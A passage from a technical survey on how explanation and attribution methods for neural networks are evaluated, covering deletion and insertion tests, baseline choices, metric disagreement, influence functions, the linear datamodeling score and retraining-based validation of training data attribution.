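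Keeping the test images secret makes it harder to choose settings that happen to suit them. It does little to stop a method from searching for explanations that score well, because, as Zhou and Shah point out, a deletion score uses only the input and the model. The method can therefore calculate its own score for a new image and improve it. A classifier cannot improve its accuracy this way, because it is not given the correct label for a test image. EVAL-X's designers could also keep their evaluator secret, but Hsia and colleagues' majority vote did not need access to it, only similar training data.

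HotpotQA, a public ranking of question-answering systems, also suggests that keeping a test set secret does not always keep its scores informative. Entrants submit answers and the sentences that support them, and the organisers score both on a hidden test set. Schuff and colleagues found that the scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of the explanations and became less informative the more researchers used them. The scores measure agreement with sentences that people had marked, not faithfulness, so the finding may not carry over to deletion tests.

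A score that people can game may still be informative when nobody is trying to game it. Hsia and colleagues show that a high score is possible without a better explanation, but they don't show that ordinary scores are inflated. An engineer who compares LIME and Integrated Gradients on her own unmodified model doesn't have to worry about a wrapper, and Zhou and Shah's results suggest that even direct optimisation can do little damage. Hsia and colleagues reply that a benchmark must meet a higher standard because it is meant to be optimised for. Efforts to lower the error rate on ImageNet led to better image classifiers, whereas a wrapper raises the explanation score without improving any explanation. This matters most when one organisation supplies both the model and the explanations. A regulator who receives both from a bank has to consider that the bank may have designed the model's behaviour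 on masked inputs to suit the test.

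## How much does the ranking depend on what counts as success?

An evaluator has to decide which features to remove, what to replace them with and what to measure afterwards. These decisions determine what the test shows about the model, so two unbiased evaluators can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

### A sufficient word and a necessary word

Suppose a program calls a film review positive if its score is above 0. The word "great" adds 1 to the score. The word "boring" subtracts 2, or adds 1 if "never" is also present. The review "great, never boring" scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the program calls it positive. Method A explains this by highlighting "great", and method B by highlighting "never".

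| Highlighted word | Score if only that word is kept | Score if only that word is removed |
|---|---|---|
| "great" (method A) | 1, positive | 1, positive |
| "never" (method B) | 0, not positive | −1, not positive |

"Great" is sufficient because the program gives the same answer when it sees only that word. It isn't necessary, because the remaining "never boring" is also positive. "Never" is the only necessary word. Removing it leaves "great, boring" and changes the score, while removing "boring" still leaves a score of 1. Method A therefore does better if the evaluator keeps only the highlighted word, and method B does better if the evaluator removes it, although both methods are right about the program.

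The ranking also depends on how many words the evaluator removes and what the evaluator measures. If each method ranks the other's top word second and the evaluator removes two words, both methods leave only "boring" and they tie. Removing "great" alone lowers the score from 2 to 1 without changing the answer, so method A gets some credit if the evaluator measures the score but none if the evaluator measures only the answer.

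### Six choices and the questions they answer

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or keep the top features | Remove: can the model manage without them? | Keep: are they enough by themselves? |
| Baseline value | A neutral value: what does the feature add compared with that value? | A slightly changed value: how sensitive is the output to the feature? |
| Fraction removed | Small: did the method find the few most important features? | Large: did it separate all the important features from the rest? |
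| Accuracy or confidence | Accuracy: does the decision change? | Confidence: does the model become less sure? |
| Signed or absolute scores | Signed: what supported this answer? | Absolute: what influenced it in either direction? |
| Average or worst case | Average: how good are the explanations overall? | Worst case: how bad can a single explanation be? |

Many studies remove the lowest-ranked features first instead of keeping the highest-ranked ones. The two procedures are closely related, since the highest-ranked features are removed last.

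The choice between average and worst-case scores matters most to someone who receives only one explanation. If a method scores 0.9 on 99 loan applications and 0 on the hundredth, its average is 0.89. A method that scores 0.85 on all 100 has a lower average, but the hundredth applicant would be much better off with it.

### What should replace a missing feature?

A linear model shows the effect of the baseline value. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 5), so the output is 8. Setting the first feature to 0 lowers the output by 3, and setting the second to 0 lowers it by 5, so the second looks more important. Subtracting 0.5 from the first feature instead lowers the output by 1.5, and subtracting 0.5 from the second lowers it by 0.5, so the first looks more important. The gradient, (3, 1), gives the right order when features are reduced by 0.5, while gradient × input, which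 multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, gives (3, 5), the right order when features are set to 0.

*Back to the Baseline* extends this to all linear models. With zeros as the fill, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients are among the methods that get the best possible deletion score. With random noise added to the features instead, the paper states that the gradient and SmoothGrad are best. But the noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises the features on average, and raising a feature with a positive weight raises the output. The gradient's order would therefore give the worst average deletion score. The paper's result holds if the noise is subtracted. Whether the noise is added or subtracted, the best ranking depends on the fill, even for a linear model, whose weights can be read directly.

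The same paper tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with up to 11 fills, including fixed colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking varied greatly with the fill, while the insertion ranking was much more stable. This stability is not a good reason to prefer insertion, because on average 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features. The paper suggests that methods score well on insertion mostly by quickly restoring enough of the image for the network to recognise it, whatever the fill. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but the resulting rankings still depended on the fill.

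*Back to the Baseline* proposes a separate fill for each network, an image that reduces the inputs to the network's last layer to zero. These fills removed more information than ordinary fills while keeping images closer to the training data. The paper rejects fills that a generative model generates to match the rest of the image. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow, so the evidence stays in the image.

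No single fill suits every purpose, and Hama and colleagues call the choice a policy that depends on the goals of the study. They describe a deletion test that replaces pixels with those of an adversarial image, which differs from the original in only a few pixels but gets a very different classification. That test correctly shows that changing a few pixels is enough to change the classification. An insertion test that starts from a blurred image may show, also correctly, that the classification depends on many pixels.

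### Do different tests agree?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compared tests on one small convolutional network and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They scored four attribution methods and an edge filter, replacing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image with either the mean colour or random colours.

When they removed the highest-ranked pixels first and replaced them with the mean colour, gradient × input scored best. With random colours, SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, scored best. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, gradient × input came last and the edge filter scored best, although it doesn't use the network. An edge filter ranks flat areas such as sky lowest, and painting over them removes little that helps to identify the object.

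Negative scores also contributed to the reversal. Gradient × input and SHAP give negative scores to pixels they treat as evidence against the network's answer, and removing the lowest-ranked pixels first removes these. Their removal should raise the network's confidence, but confidence was already above 99% on 59% of the images, so it could barely rise there. Both methods did worse than random removal over all the images, but better on the 1,600 images with confidence of 80% or less.

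Tomsett and colleagues then measured whether each test ranked the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between raters:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The agreement score is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for random ones. The highest score was 0.48, so the rankings from different images disagreed about half as much as random rankings would. The edge filter was easy to rank consistently, and without it the highest score was 0.37. Researchers often treat scores below 0.65 as unreliable.

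This check assumes that an ideal metric would rank the methods in the same order on every image, as *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) states. But one method may really be better for images of frogs and another for images of ships. So a low alpha is a good reason not to use an average ranking to choose an explanation for a single image, but a weaker reason to think the test measures badly.

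The tests also gave conflicting results about which images a given method explained well. Tomsett and colleagues correlated the scores from the two removal orders across all the images, and the correlations ranged from 0.11 for the edge filter to 0.77 for SHAP. They appear to have used the raw scores. If so, the positive correlations indicate disagreement, because a high score is good in one order and bad in the other. A likely reason is that the model's confidence drops easily on some images whichever pixels are removed.

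In a larger comparison, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight attribution methods in 26 test cases, which combined six convolutional networks, four image datasets and both removal orders. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their Spearman correlation was above 0.8.

| What changed between the two rankings | Strongly correlated pairs |
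|---|---|
| the network | 2 of 18 |
| the dataset | 5 of 18 |
| the removal order | 0 of 9 |

The threshold is strict, and some of the other pairs had correlations between 0.6 and 0.8, which is still considerable agreement. Measurement noise is probably not the main cause of the differences, because rankings taken at several points in one network's training were almost the same. Rong and colleagues designed ROAD to make the two removal orders agree, but it produced no strong correlations in the four cases where Duan and colleagues tried it.

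Duan and colleagues combine the 26 rankings into one leaderboard called Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods, they count how often one beats the other and convert the result to log-odds. A method that won 20 of the 26 cases against a rival would lead by ln(20/6) = 1.20. They then look for a score for each method so that the differences between scores match these leads. Gradient × input came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07. Deconvolution, an early method for tracing signals back through a network, came last with −3.97.

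They expect the biases of individual settings to become more neutral as the cases become more varied. This is reasonable for biases in different directions, but a bias common to all the cases stays in the average. For example, filling every gap with zeros would favour the two leading methods if the networks behaved at all like linear models. A combined rank also gives equal weight to identifying sufficient features and identifying necessary ones, even if the user needs only one of these.

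### Testing the tests

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one faithfulness score ranks the gradient first of three methods and another ranks it last. Nobody can check directly which score is valid without the correct explanations, so the paper's framework, MetaQuantus, tests scores for two kinds of failure.

The first test adds noise to the input or the model's weights, but too little to change the predicted class. A good score should hardly change. The second test makes a disruptive change, such as randomising the input or the model, and a good score should change clearly. Hedström and colleagues alter only inputs and models because they can check how those alterations affect the prediction.

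A score can pass both tests and still be invalid. For example, a score could multiply the model's confidence by the smoothness of the attribution map. Slight noise would barely change the confidence, and randomising the model would usually lower it a lot, so the score could respond to both as required. It would also rank smooth maps above rough ones fairly consistently, but it would not measure whether the map highlights the right pixels.

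Adebayo and colleagues proposed a similar check for attribution methods in 2018. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, or trained it on scrambled labels, and compared the new maps with the old. According to Hama and colleagues' summary of the results, some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, and some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector. People should not use a map to explain what a network learned if the map stays the same when that learning is removed.

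A method can pass this check without explaining anything about the network. For example, it could use the network's weights only to seed a random number generator that sets each pixel's score. Any change to the weights would then change the whole map.

Failing the check is not always conclusive either. According to Hedström and colleagues, several research groups have found confounders, which are factors other than the method's quality that affect the result. The input features can be one such factor. Suppose a linear model has weights (3, 2, 5) and the input is (1, 0, 0), like a digit image in which most pixels are black. Gradient × input gives (3, 0, 0). With random weights (0.4, −1, 2), it gives (0.4, 0, 0). If a researcher scales both maps so that the largest value is 1, they are identical, and the method appears to ignore the model. But before scaling, each map correctly described how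 its model reached its output from a baseline of zero. Passing the check is therefore at most a necessary condition for a good method, and only when the two models should have visibly different explanations.

### The same attribution with opposite advice

An explanation can correctly account for how a prediction differs from a baseline and still be useless for the decision someone has to make. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, measured on a scale where the applicant has 1 and the baseline is 0. Under model P, the loan score equals income. Under model Q, the score rises from 0 to 1.5 as income goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 when income is 1. Both models score the applicant at 1 and the baseline at 0, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values attribute 1 to income under either model. But earning slightly more would raise the applicant's score under P and lower it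 under Q.

A deletion test would not reveal the problem, because setting income to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 under both models, as the attribution predicts.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this result. It applies to attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
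- Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem concerns someone who uses only the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near an input, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts". Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, over all the models that fit it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true. For any rule the person could use,

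specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip also reaches 1, scoring one half on each. The proof constructs two models that, like P and Q, behave in opposite ways near the input but receive the same attribution. It assumes that the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent, and that the baseline includes values away from the input.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce a model like Q. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with a family of simple curves, for which the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and measured how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing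 in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

The image result concerns single pixels, and few people use an attribution map to find out what would happen if one pixel became slightly brighter. The experiments show that the difference from Integrated Gradients' baseline is poor evidence about small changes, but they don't show that the method is wrong about that difference. If a faithfulness score is reported without a specified use, even a high score therefore doesn't assure an applicant that the explanation identifies what she should change.

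Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then, where possible, querying the model directly. Suppose a model's output never changes by more than a feature does, and an engineer wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By their formula, n random queries detect such an effect with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 92% for five queries. For ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, they estimate that detecting an effect over 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries.

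### One general score or one score for each task?

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) accept that what makes an explanation good varies across applications, but in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* they still propose a single metric that combines sufficiency, necessity and brevity. The metric takes the model's accuracy with only the highlighted pixels, then subtracts the model's accuracy with only the other pixels and a penalty for the share of the image highlighted.

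For the film review, the combined metric gives a higher score to an explanation that contains both the sufficient word and the necessary one, which is better than either method's answer. On the accuracy part of the metric, "great" gets 1 − 1 = 0, because the program is right when given only that word and also when given only the other two. "Never" gets 0 − 0 = 0. Highlighting both words gets 1 − 0 = 1, because the program classifies "great, never" as positive but not "boring". Highlighting the whole review also gets 1 but has a larger penalty.

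The metric's size penalty also favours explanations that highlight small regions. If a model uses a large part of an image, an explanation that correctly shows this gets a lower score. Singh and colleagues search for the highlighting threshold that gives the highest score, and they train a network to produce explanations that maximise a version of the metric, so their own method's score is open to the Goodhart effect.

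The case for a general score is mostly practical. A researcher who publishes a new attribution method cannot know how people will use it, and a separate test for every use would make methods hard to compare. A general score can at least help rule out poor methods. In Duan and colleagues' leaderboard, deconvolution scored three points below the next method, a much clearer difference than the quarter point between the top two.

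To choose a method for a particular job, an evaluator has to test the methods on that job. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its X-ray model relies on watermarks. An evaluator can alter the watermark in many images, record whether the output changes, and count how often each attribution method correctly indicates whether the watermark affected the output. The result may not carry over to another model or another kind of error.

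Engineers could answer the watermark question with direct queries and no attribution, but only because someone had already thought of watermarks. They can't query every possible region of an image, but they can use an attribution to choose where to look, then run queries to check whether it was right. For this use, a good measure of success is how many real errors an engineer finds with a fixed number of queries, compared with the number found using an edge filter or a random map.

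## How is retraining used to test claims about training data?

Retraining tests training data attribution more directly than it tests feature attribution, which describes the original model rather than the retrained one. Saying that a document caused an answer usually means that the model would have answered differently without it, and researchers can check this by training a model without the document. Each check requires a full training run, so researchers can try only a few of the possible removals, and their assessment of a method depends on which ones they choose.

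### Leaving out one example

Leave-one-out retraining trains a model on everything except one example, z. The researcher then compares the two models' loss, a measure of error, on a chosen test input called the query:

effect of z = query loss without z − query loss with z

A positive effect means the training example z helped. The researcher repeats the retraining for several examples, then correlates the measured effects with those an attribution method predicted.

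If the training data contains two exact copies of an example, removing only one and retraining has little effect because the other remains, as with the fever alarm's two columns. An attribution of zero to both copies would therefore pass this test.

Hardly any attribution method passes the leave-one-out test on neural networks. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, compared nine attribution algorithms. All nine agreed with leave-one-out retraining better than chance for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but none did for neural networks. One of the nine, TRAK, compresses gradients by random projection (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, *TRAK*). It did much better than chance in a test that removes many examples at once. Similarly, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), every method's correlation with the retraining results fell sharply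 when only one example was removed.

One explanation is that leave-one-out retraining is a poor target, since the effect of a single example can be smaller than the random difference between two training runs. The 2024 paper cites several earlier studies, including one by Epifano and colleagues, that give similar reasons to doubt leave-one-out results as a yardstick. The other explanation is that the methods calculate something other than the leave-one-out effect.

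### The influence function

Many attribution methods approximate the influence function, a statistical tool from the 1970s that estimates the effect of removing a training example without having to retrain the model. Suppose training finds the weights θ\* that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N examples. To reduce the importance of an example z by a small amount ε, we would minimise J(θ) − εL(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Setting ε to 1/N removes z completely.

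At the new minimum the slope is zero, so ∇J(θ) = ε∇L(z, θ). Differentiating both sides with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H × dθ/dε = ∇L(z, θ\*). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how J curves around its minimum. Following this rate of change in a straight line as far as ε = 1/N gives

θ without z ≈ θ\* + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

and multiplying the change in θ by the query's gradient gives the predicted change in the query's loss.

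For example, a model might predict a single number θ for the readings 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a loss of ½(θ − x)² on each reading x. The best θ is the average, 3, and H is 1. The gradient for the reading 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it will change θ by ¼ × (−3) = −0.75. The true change is −1, because the average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. If there were 100 readings and the removed one was still 3 above the average, the predicted change would be −0.03 and the true change −0.0303.

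The derivation assumes that J has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction, that training has reached that minimum, and that the removal is small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets the first condition. A deep network usually has many minima, and some directions may be flat, in which case H has no inverse. Engineers also often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. To get an answer anyway, researchers add a damping term to H and approximate its inverse.

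### The dispute over fragility

In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence functions with leave-one-out retraining in deep networks. They found that the two often disagreed, and that agreement varied with the network's width and depth, the penalty on large weights and the choice of query. They concluded that influence functions in deep learning are fragile.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement into five parts:

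1. Retraining starts from the initial weights and may reach a different minimum, while the influence function describes a change that starts from the trained weights.
2. Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights.
3. If the original training stopped early, the weights can change simply because of further training, whichever example is missing.
4. The real response to a removal is curved, and the formula follows a straight line.
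5. The program only approximates the inverse of H.

They regard only the last two as errors. The first three mean that the influence function estimates a different quantity, and these three accounted for most of the disagreement in the networks they tested, which included image classifiers and small language models.

Bae and colleagues then wrote down the question that they think influence functions do answer. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, and it is the set of weights that minimises

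average change in the training predictions − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2) × squared distance from the trained weights

where λ is the damping. The network should do worse on z while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were. Anyone can compute this by training the existing network a little further on the new objective, so it can serve as a ground truth. The table gives the rank correlation between influence estimates and three such targets for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, with 20 random examples removed one at a time.

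| Network | Retrained from the initial weights | Retrained from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| two-layer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Twenty removals give only rough estimates, but the last column clearly differs from the first. Basu and colleagues' observation therefore holds. Bae and colleagues reproduce it but dispute the conclusion drawn from it.

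Their new target includes the same damping and the same closeness to the trained network as the influence function, so good agreement mainly shows that the estimate is accurate under those conditions. Whether that target is the right one depends on what the user needs. Bae and colleagues argue that it is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, which doesn't require exact retraining results. An author who wants to know whether a model could have written a passage without her book does need the retraining result, so the first column is the relevant one for her.

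*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the new target when it applied influence functions to language models. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal for cases where someone has the final model but no record of how it was trained. It treats attribution in these cases as measuring how sensitive the model is to each example, and proposes further training as the gold standard.

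### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) removes many examples at once, which makes the effects large enough to measure. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, credit it to the TRAK paper and describe it as the standard measure. A researcher draws M random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and retrains on each. If τᵢ is the attribution score of example i for a query, the predicted output for a subset S is the sum of the scores of the examples in it:

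g(S) = Σ τᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

LDS = ρ([g(S₁), …, g(S_M)], [f(S₁), …, f(S_M)])

Here f(S) is the output of a model retrained on S, usually averaged over several random seeds, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. The final score is the average over many queries.

Suppose four training examples, A, B, C and D, have scores of 4, 2, 1 and −2, and we retrain on each of the six possible pairs.

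| Examples kept | Predicted output | Rank | Retrained output | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| A and C | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 | 5.5 | 1 |
| B and C | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| A and D | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| B and D | 2 − 2 = 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| C and D | 1 − 2 = −1 | 6 | −1 | 6 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's formula for six items gives 1 − 6 × 4/(6 × 35) = 0.89.

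The retrained models don't depend on the attribution method, so one set can be used to test any number of methods and queries. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) drew 100 random halves of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On each half, they trained five copies of GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used these 500 models to test every method in the comparison on 487 queries.

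LoRIF, their own method, approximates influence functions and compresses the stored gradients of the training examples. Its best setting reached an LDS of 0.34, compared with 0.31 for LoGRA, the method it builds on. EK-FAC, an older approximation that recalculates every training gradient for each batch of queries, reached 0.39 but took 20 hours, while LoRIF took under five minutes once it had stored the gradients. Comparing the model's internal representations of the query and the training examples, which requires no gradients, scored 0.01.

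### Differentiating the whole training run

An LDS between 0.3 and 0.4 is a modest correlation. *MAGIC* reports much higher ones, using a method that drops the assumption of a single minimum. Training is a long chain of small updates, and each update depends on the weights given to the examples in its batch. MAGIC works backwards through the updates and adds up how a slight change in an example's weight would affect the final output through each one. The total is the exact derivative of the output with respect to that example's weight.

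Most evaluations test predictions of how a new model would behave on average. *MAGIC* instead fixes the random seed and predicts how one particular model would have turned out without some of its training examples. With a random 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, its LDS for a small image classifier was 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, its LDS was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing.

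A straight-line prediction can match retraining almost perfectly in a deep network if the derivative is exact, little training data is removed and the randomness is fixed. The poor agreement that Basu and colleagues found therefore does not prove that the approach fails in deep networks. MAGIC's scores fall as the share of data removed grows towards 20%, because the response curves away from the straight line.

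The result appears reproducible. *Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source library, fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, retrained it 400 times, and obtained scores for MAGIC and two other methods comparable to the published ones.

The method has two practical limits. It works only if small changes in the data lead to smooth changes in the result, and engineers may have to modify their training procedure to achieve this. It also has to process each query separately, and each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Li and colleagues' 487 queries would take as much compute as training about 1,500 to 2,400 models, several times the 500 they trained to compute the LDS.

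The score of 0.96 comes from a test that removes 1% of the data and fixes the seed, while the score of 0.34 comes from one that removes half the data and averages over seeds. EK-FAC scored below 0.4 in both papers, so the gap between methods is real, but an LDS means little unless the fraction of data removed is reported with it.

### What a high LDS can hide

The LDS is a rank correlation, so it stays at 0.89 if we multiply the four scores in the example by 100, even though the predicted outputs become absurd. Errors of scale also occur in practice. In *MAGIC*'s experiments, the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were not even of the right order of magnitude and had to be rescaled to fit on the same graph as the true losses.

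The LDS cannot show whether an example raises or lowers the output. Adding 3 to every score gives 7, 5, 4 and 1. Every subset has two members, so every prediction rises by 6, and the ranking and the LDS stay the same. But D's score has changed from −2 to 1, so D now appears to raise the output.

Random subsets also differ from the removals most people ask about. Suppose a publisher has 20 articles in the training data and wants to know what the model would be like without them. A random half of the data has about a one in a million chance of leaving out all 20, so 100 such subsets will almost certainly not test that removal.

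For the same reason, the score can be high even when the top of the ranking is wrong. Suppose one document has a true effect of 10 on a query, and 10,000 others have effects of 1 or −1, in equal numbers. An attribution that gives the top document 0 and gets all the others right would identify the wrong document as the most important. It would still have an LDS of about 0.99, because the small effects together account for 99% of the variation between random halves.

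The third problem is that adding up scores assumes examples do not interact. Suppose A and B are copies, and the output is 1 if the training data contains at least one of them and 0 otherwise. Of the six possible pairs of A, B, C and D, only C and D together give an output of 0. The best possible scores are equal for the two copies and lower for the others, such as 1, 1, 0 and 0. These scores predict 2 for A and B together and 1 for either copy with C or D, although the outputs are all the same. The LDS is at most 0.77 because a sum of individual scores cannot represent the fact that one copy is enough.

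*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) states that different patterns of joint effects can produce the same individual scores, so testing the scores cannot distinguish between them. For example, if the output were 1 only when both copies were present, each copy's Shapley value would be ½, the same as when one copy is enough. But training on one copy gives an output of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The paper therefore also compares a method's prediction for each subset with the retrained output, without first reducing the prediction to individual scores.

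### Removing the top-ranked group

A more targeted test is to remove the examples that an attribution method ranks highest for a query, retrain the model, and measure how much worse it does on that query. This is close to what the publisher wants to know, and it would reveal whether a method had missed the most important document. The test resembles ROAR, but removes training examples instead of pixels, and it needs a control for the same reason. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) retrains GPT-2 without the top-ranked blocks of text, compares the result with retraining after the same number of blocks are removed at random, and also reports the LDS.

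The two tests can rank methods differently. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the paper's own method, SOURCE, had the best LDS on every task except one, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. On that task, SOURCE still beat the other methods in the test that removes groups of training examples.

Li and colleagues ran a group-removal test on ten queries, with three seeds for each removal. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better. The table gives the average change in perplexity compared with a model trained on all the data.

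| Share removed | Top-ranked, LoRIF | Top-ranked, LoGRA | Bottom-ranked, LoRIF | Bottom-ranked, LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 examples (0.06%) | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

Removing the bottom quarter improved the predictions even though the model then trained for a quarter fewer steps. This is good evidence that low-scoring text is unhelpful for the query, which an LDS could not establish. The difference between the two methods is small, and when top-ranked text is removed, it exceeds the uncertainty between queries only at 25%.

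This comparison had no random control, so part of each increase in the top-ranked columns may come from the shorter training. Training was shorter by the same number of steps for both methods, so the comparison between them is fair.

Group removal requires many training runs because each combination of method, query and group size needs its own models. Testing two methods on ten queries, with four group sizes, two ends of the ranking and three seeds, takes 480 runs, almost as many as the LDS required for 487 queries. Redundancy can also distort its results, as it does with ROAR. A method that splits the credit between two copies of a document causes both to be removed, and can score better than a method that correctly predicts that removing either copy alone changes nothing.

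### Training further on selected examples

When retraining takes too much compute, researchers can add examples instead of removing them. In the tail-patch test, they train the finished model for one more step on the examples that an attribution method ranks highest, then measure how much the probability of the query's text rises. Li and colleagues used this test on two larger models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B. On OLMo-3-7B, the probability rose by 0.99% with the examples LoRIF ranked highest and by 0.55% with LoGRA's. On Apertus-70B, the increases were 0.39% and 0.18%.

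Taking another training step on an example measures what the example would teach the model now, which can differ from what it taught the model originally. If a model learned a fact from a single document and already fits that document closely, the document's gradient is close to zero and another step on it changes almost nothing. Yet a model retrained without the document would not learn the fact. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) likewise notes that the examples that influenced a model most need not be the best ones to train it on next, and argues that researchers should judge attribution by how much it improves decisions about pretraining.

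Li and colleagues defend the tail-patch test with a comparison on GPT2-small, where methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores, except for the method that compares internal representations. But many of the points in that comparison are different settings of closely related gradient-based methods.

The tail-patch test may also favour such methods. The simplest of them, GradDot, takes the dot product of a training example's gradient and the query's gradient, which roughly predicts what one more training step would do. On GPT2-small, GradDot's LDS was less than a fifth of LoGRA's, while on OLMo-3-7B its tail-patch score was three quarters of LoGRA's. The models differ, so this is only weak evidence that the two tests measure different things.

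*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked its tail-patch results by retraining from scratch without the top 20, 50 or 100 training examples. Retraining is a better check than tail-patching because it directly measures the effect of removing examples, but the paper used it for only four test samples.

### How large a model have researchers retrained?

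In these experiments, the largest language models trained from scratch on many subsets are about the size of GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters. *MAGIC* uses Gemma-2B, which has two billion, but repeats only the fine-tuning, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Li and colleagues consider repeated retraining infeasible for models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

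In their timings, computing one gradient for each of OLMo-3-7B's 2.2 million fine-tuning examples took about 68 hours on a single processor. If training takes as long per example, one pass through half the data would take 34 hours, and 500 such runs would take 17,000 hours, or almost two years. A large company could spread this over many processors. Repeating the pretraining would be much harder because it uses far more text.

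Most efforts to reduce the computation the LDS requires try to get more information from each retrained model. Vary and colleagues correct for random variation statistically and report the same accuracy with two to five times fewer retrainings. This helps at the scale of GPT-2 but is too small a saving to offset a several-hundredfold increase in model size. They have published their retrained models' outputs, and Deng and colleagues supply trained models with their library. Sharing these resources makes comparisons more consistent and reduces the computation they need, but it also lets researchers tune their methods to the same few subsets.

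Newer benchmarks for language models often test something else. *DataDignity* (2026) counts how often a method ranks the right document in its top ten, for models including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary text search did deceptively well on plain questions, but its results could drop sharply when the questions were indirect or contained noise. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* changes one property of the training text at a time while keeping the training procedure fixed, and finds that redundant and distracting text makes attribution worse.

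The remaining option is to retrain small models and assume that the results carry over to large ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) describes this as current practice for predicting the effect of training data, but notes that a change in the data does not affect small and large models identically. If an attribution method accurately predicts the results of retraining GPT2-small, any claim about its accuracy on a model 500 times larger is still an extrapolation.

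## How much of a retraining result is random variation between runs?

Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds give different outputs, so part of any retraining result does not depend on what researchers removed. This retraining noise comes from the initial weights, the order of the examples and, in many networks, dropout, which switches off random units during training. The result of a retraining test also depends on the random run that produced the explained model and on any random numbers the attribution method uses.

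### What ROAR's five repetitions measure

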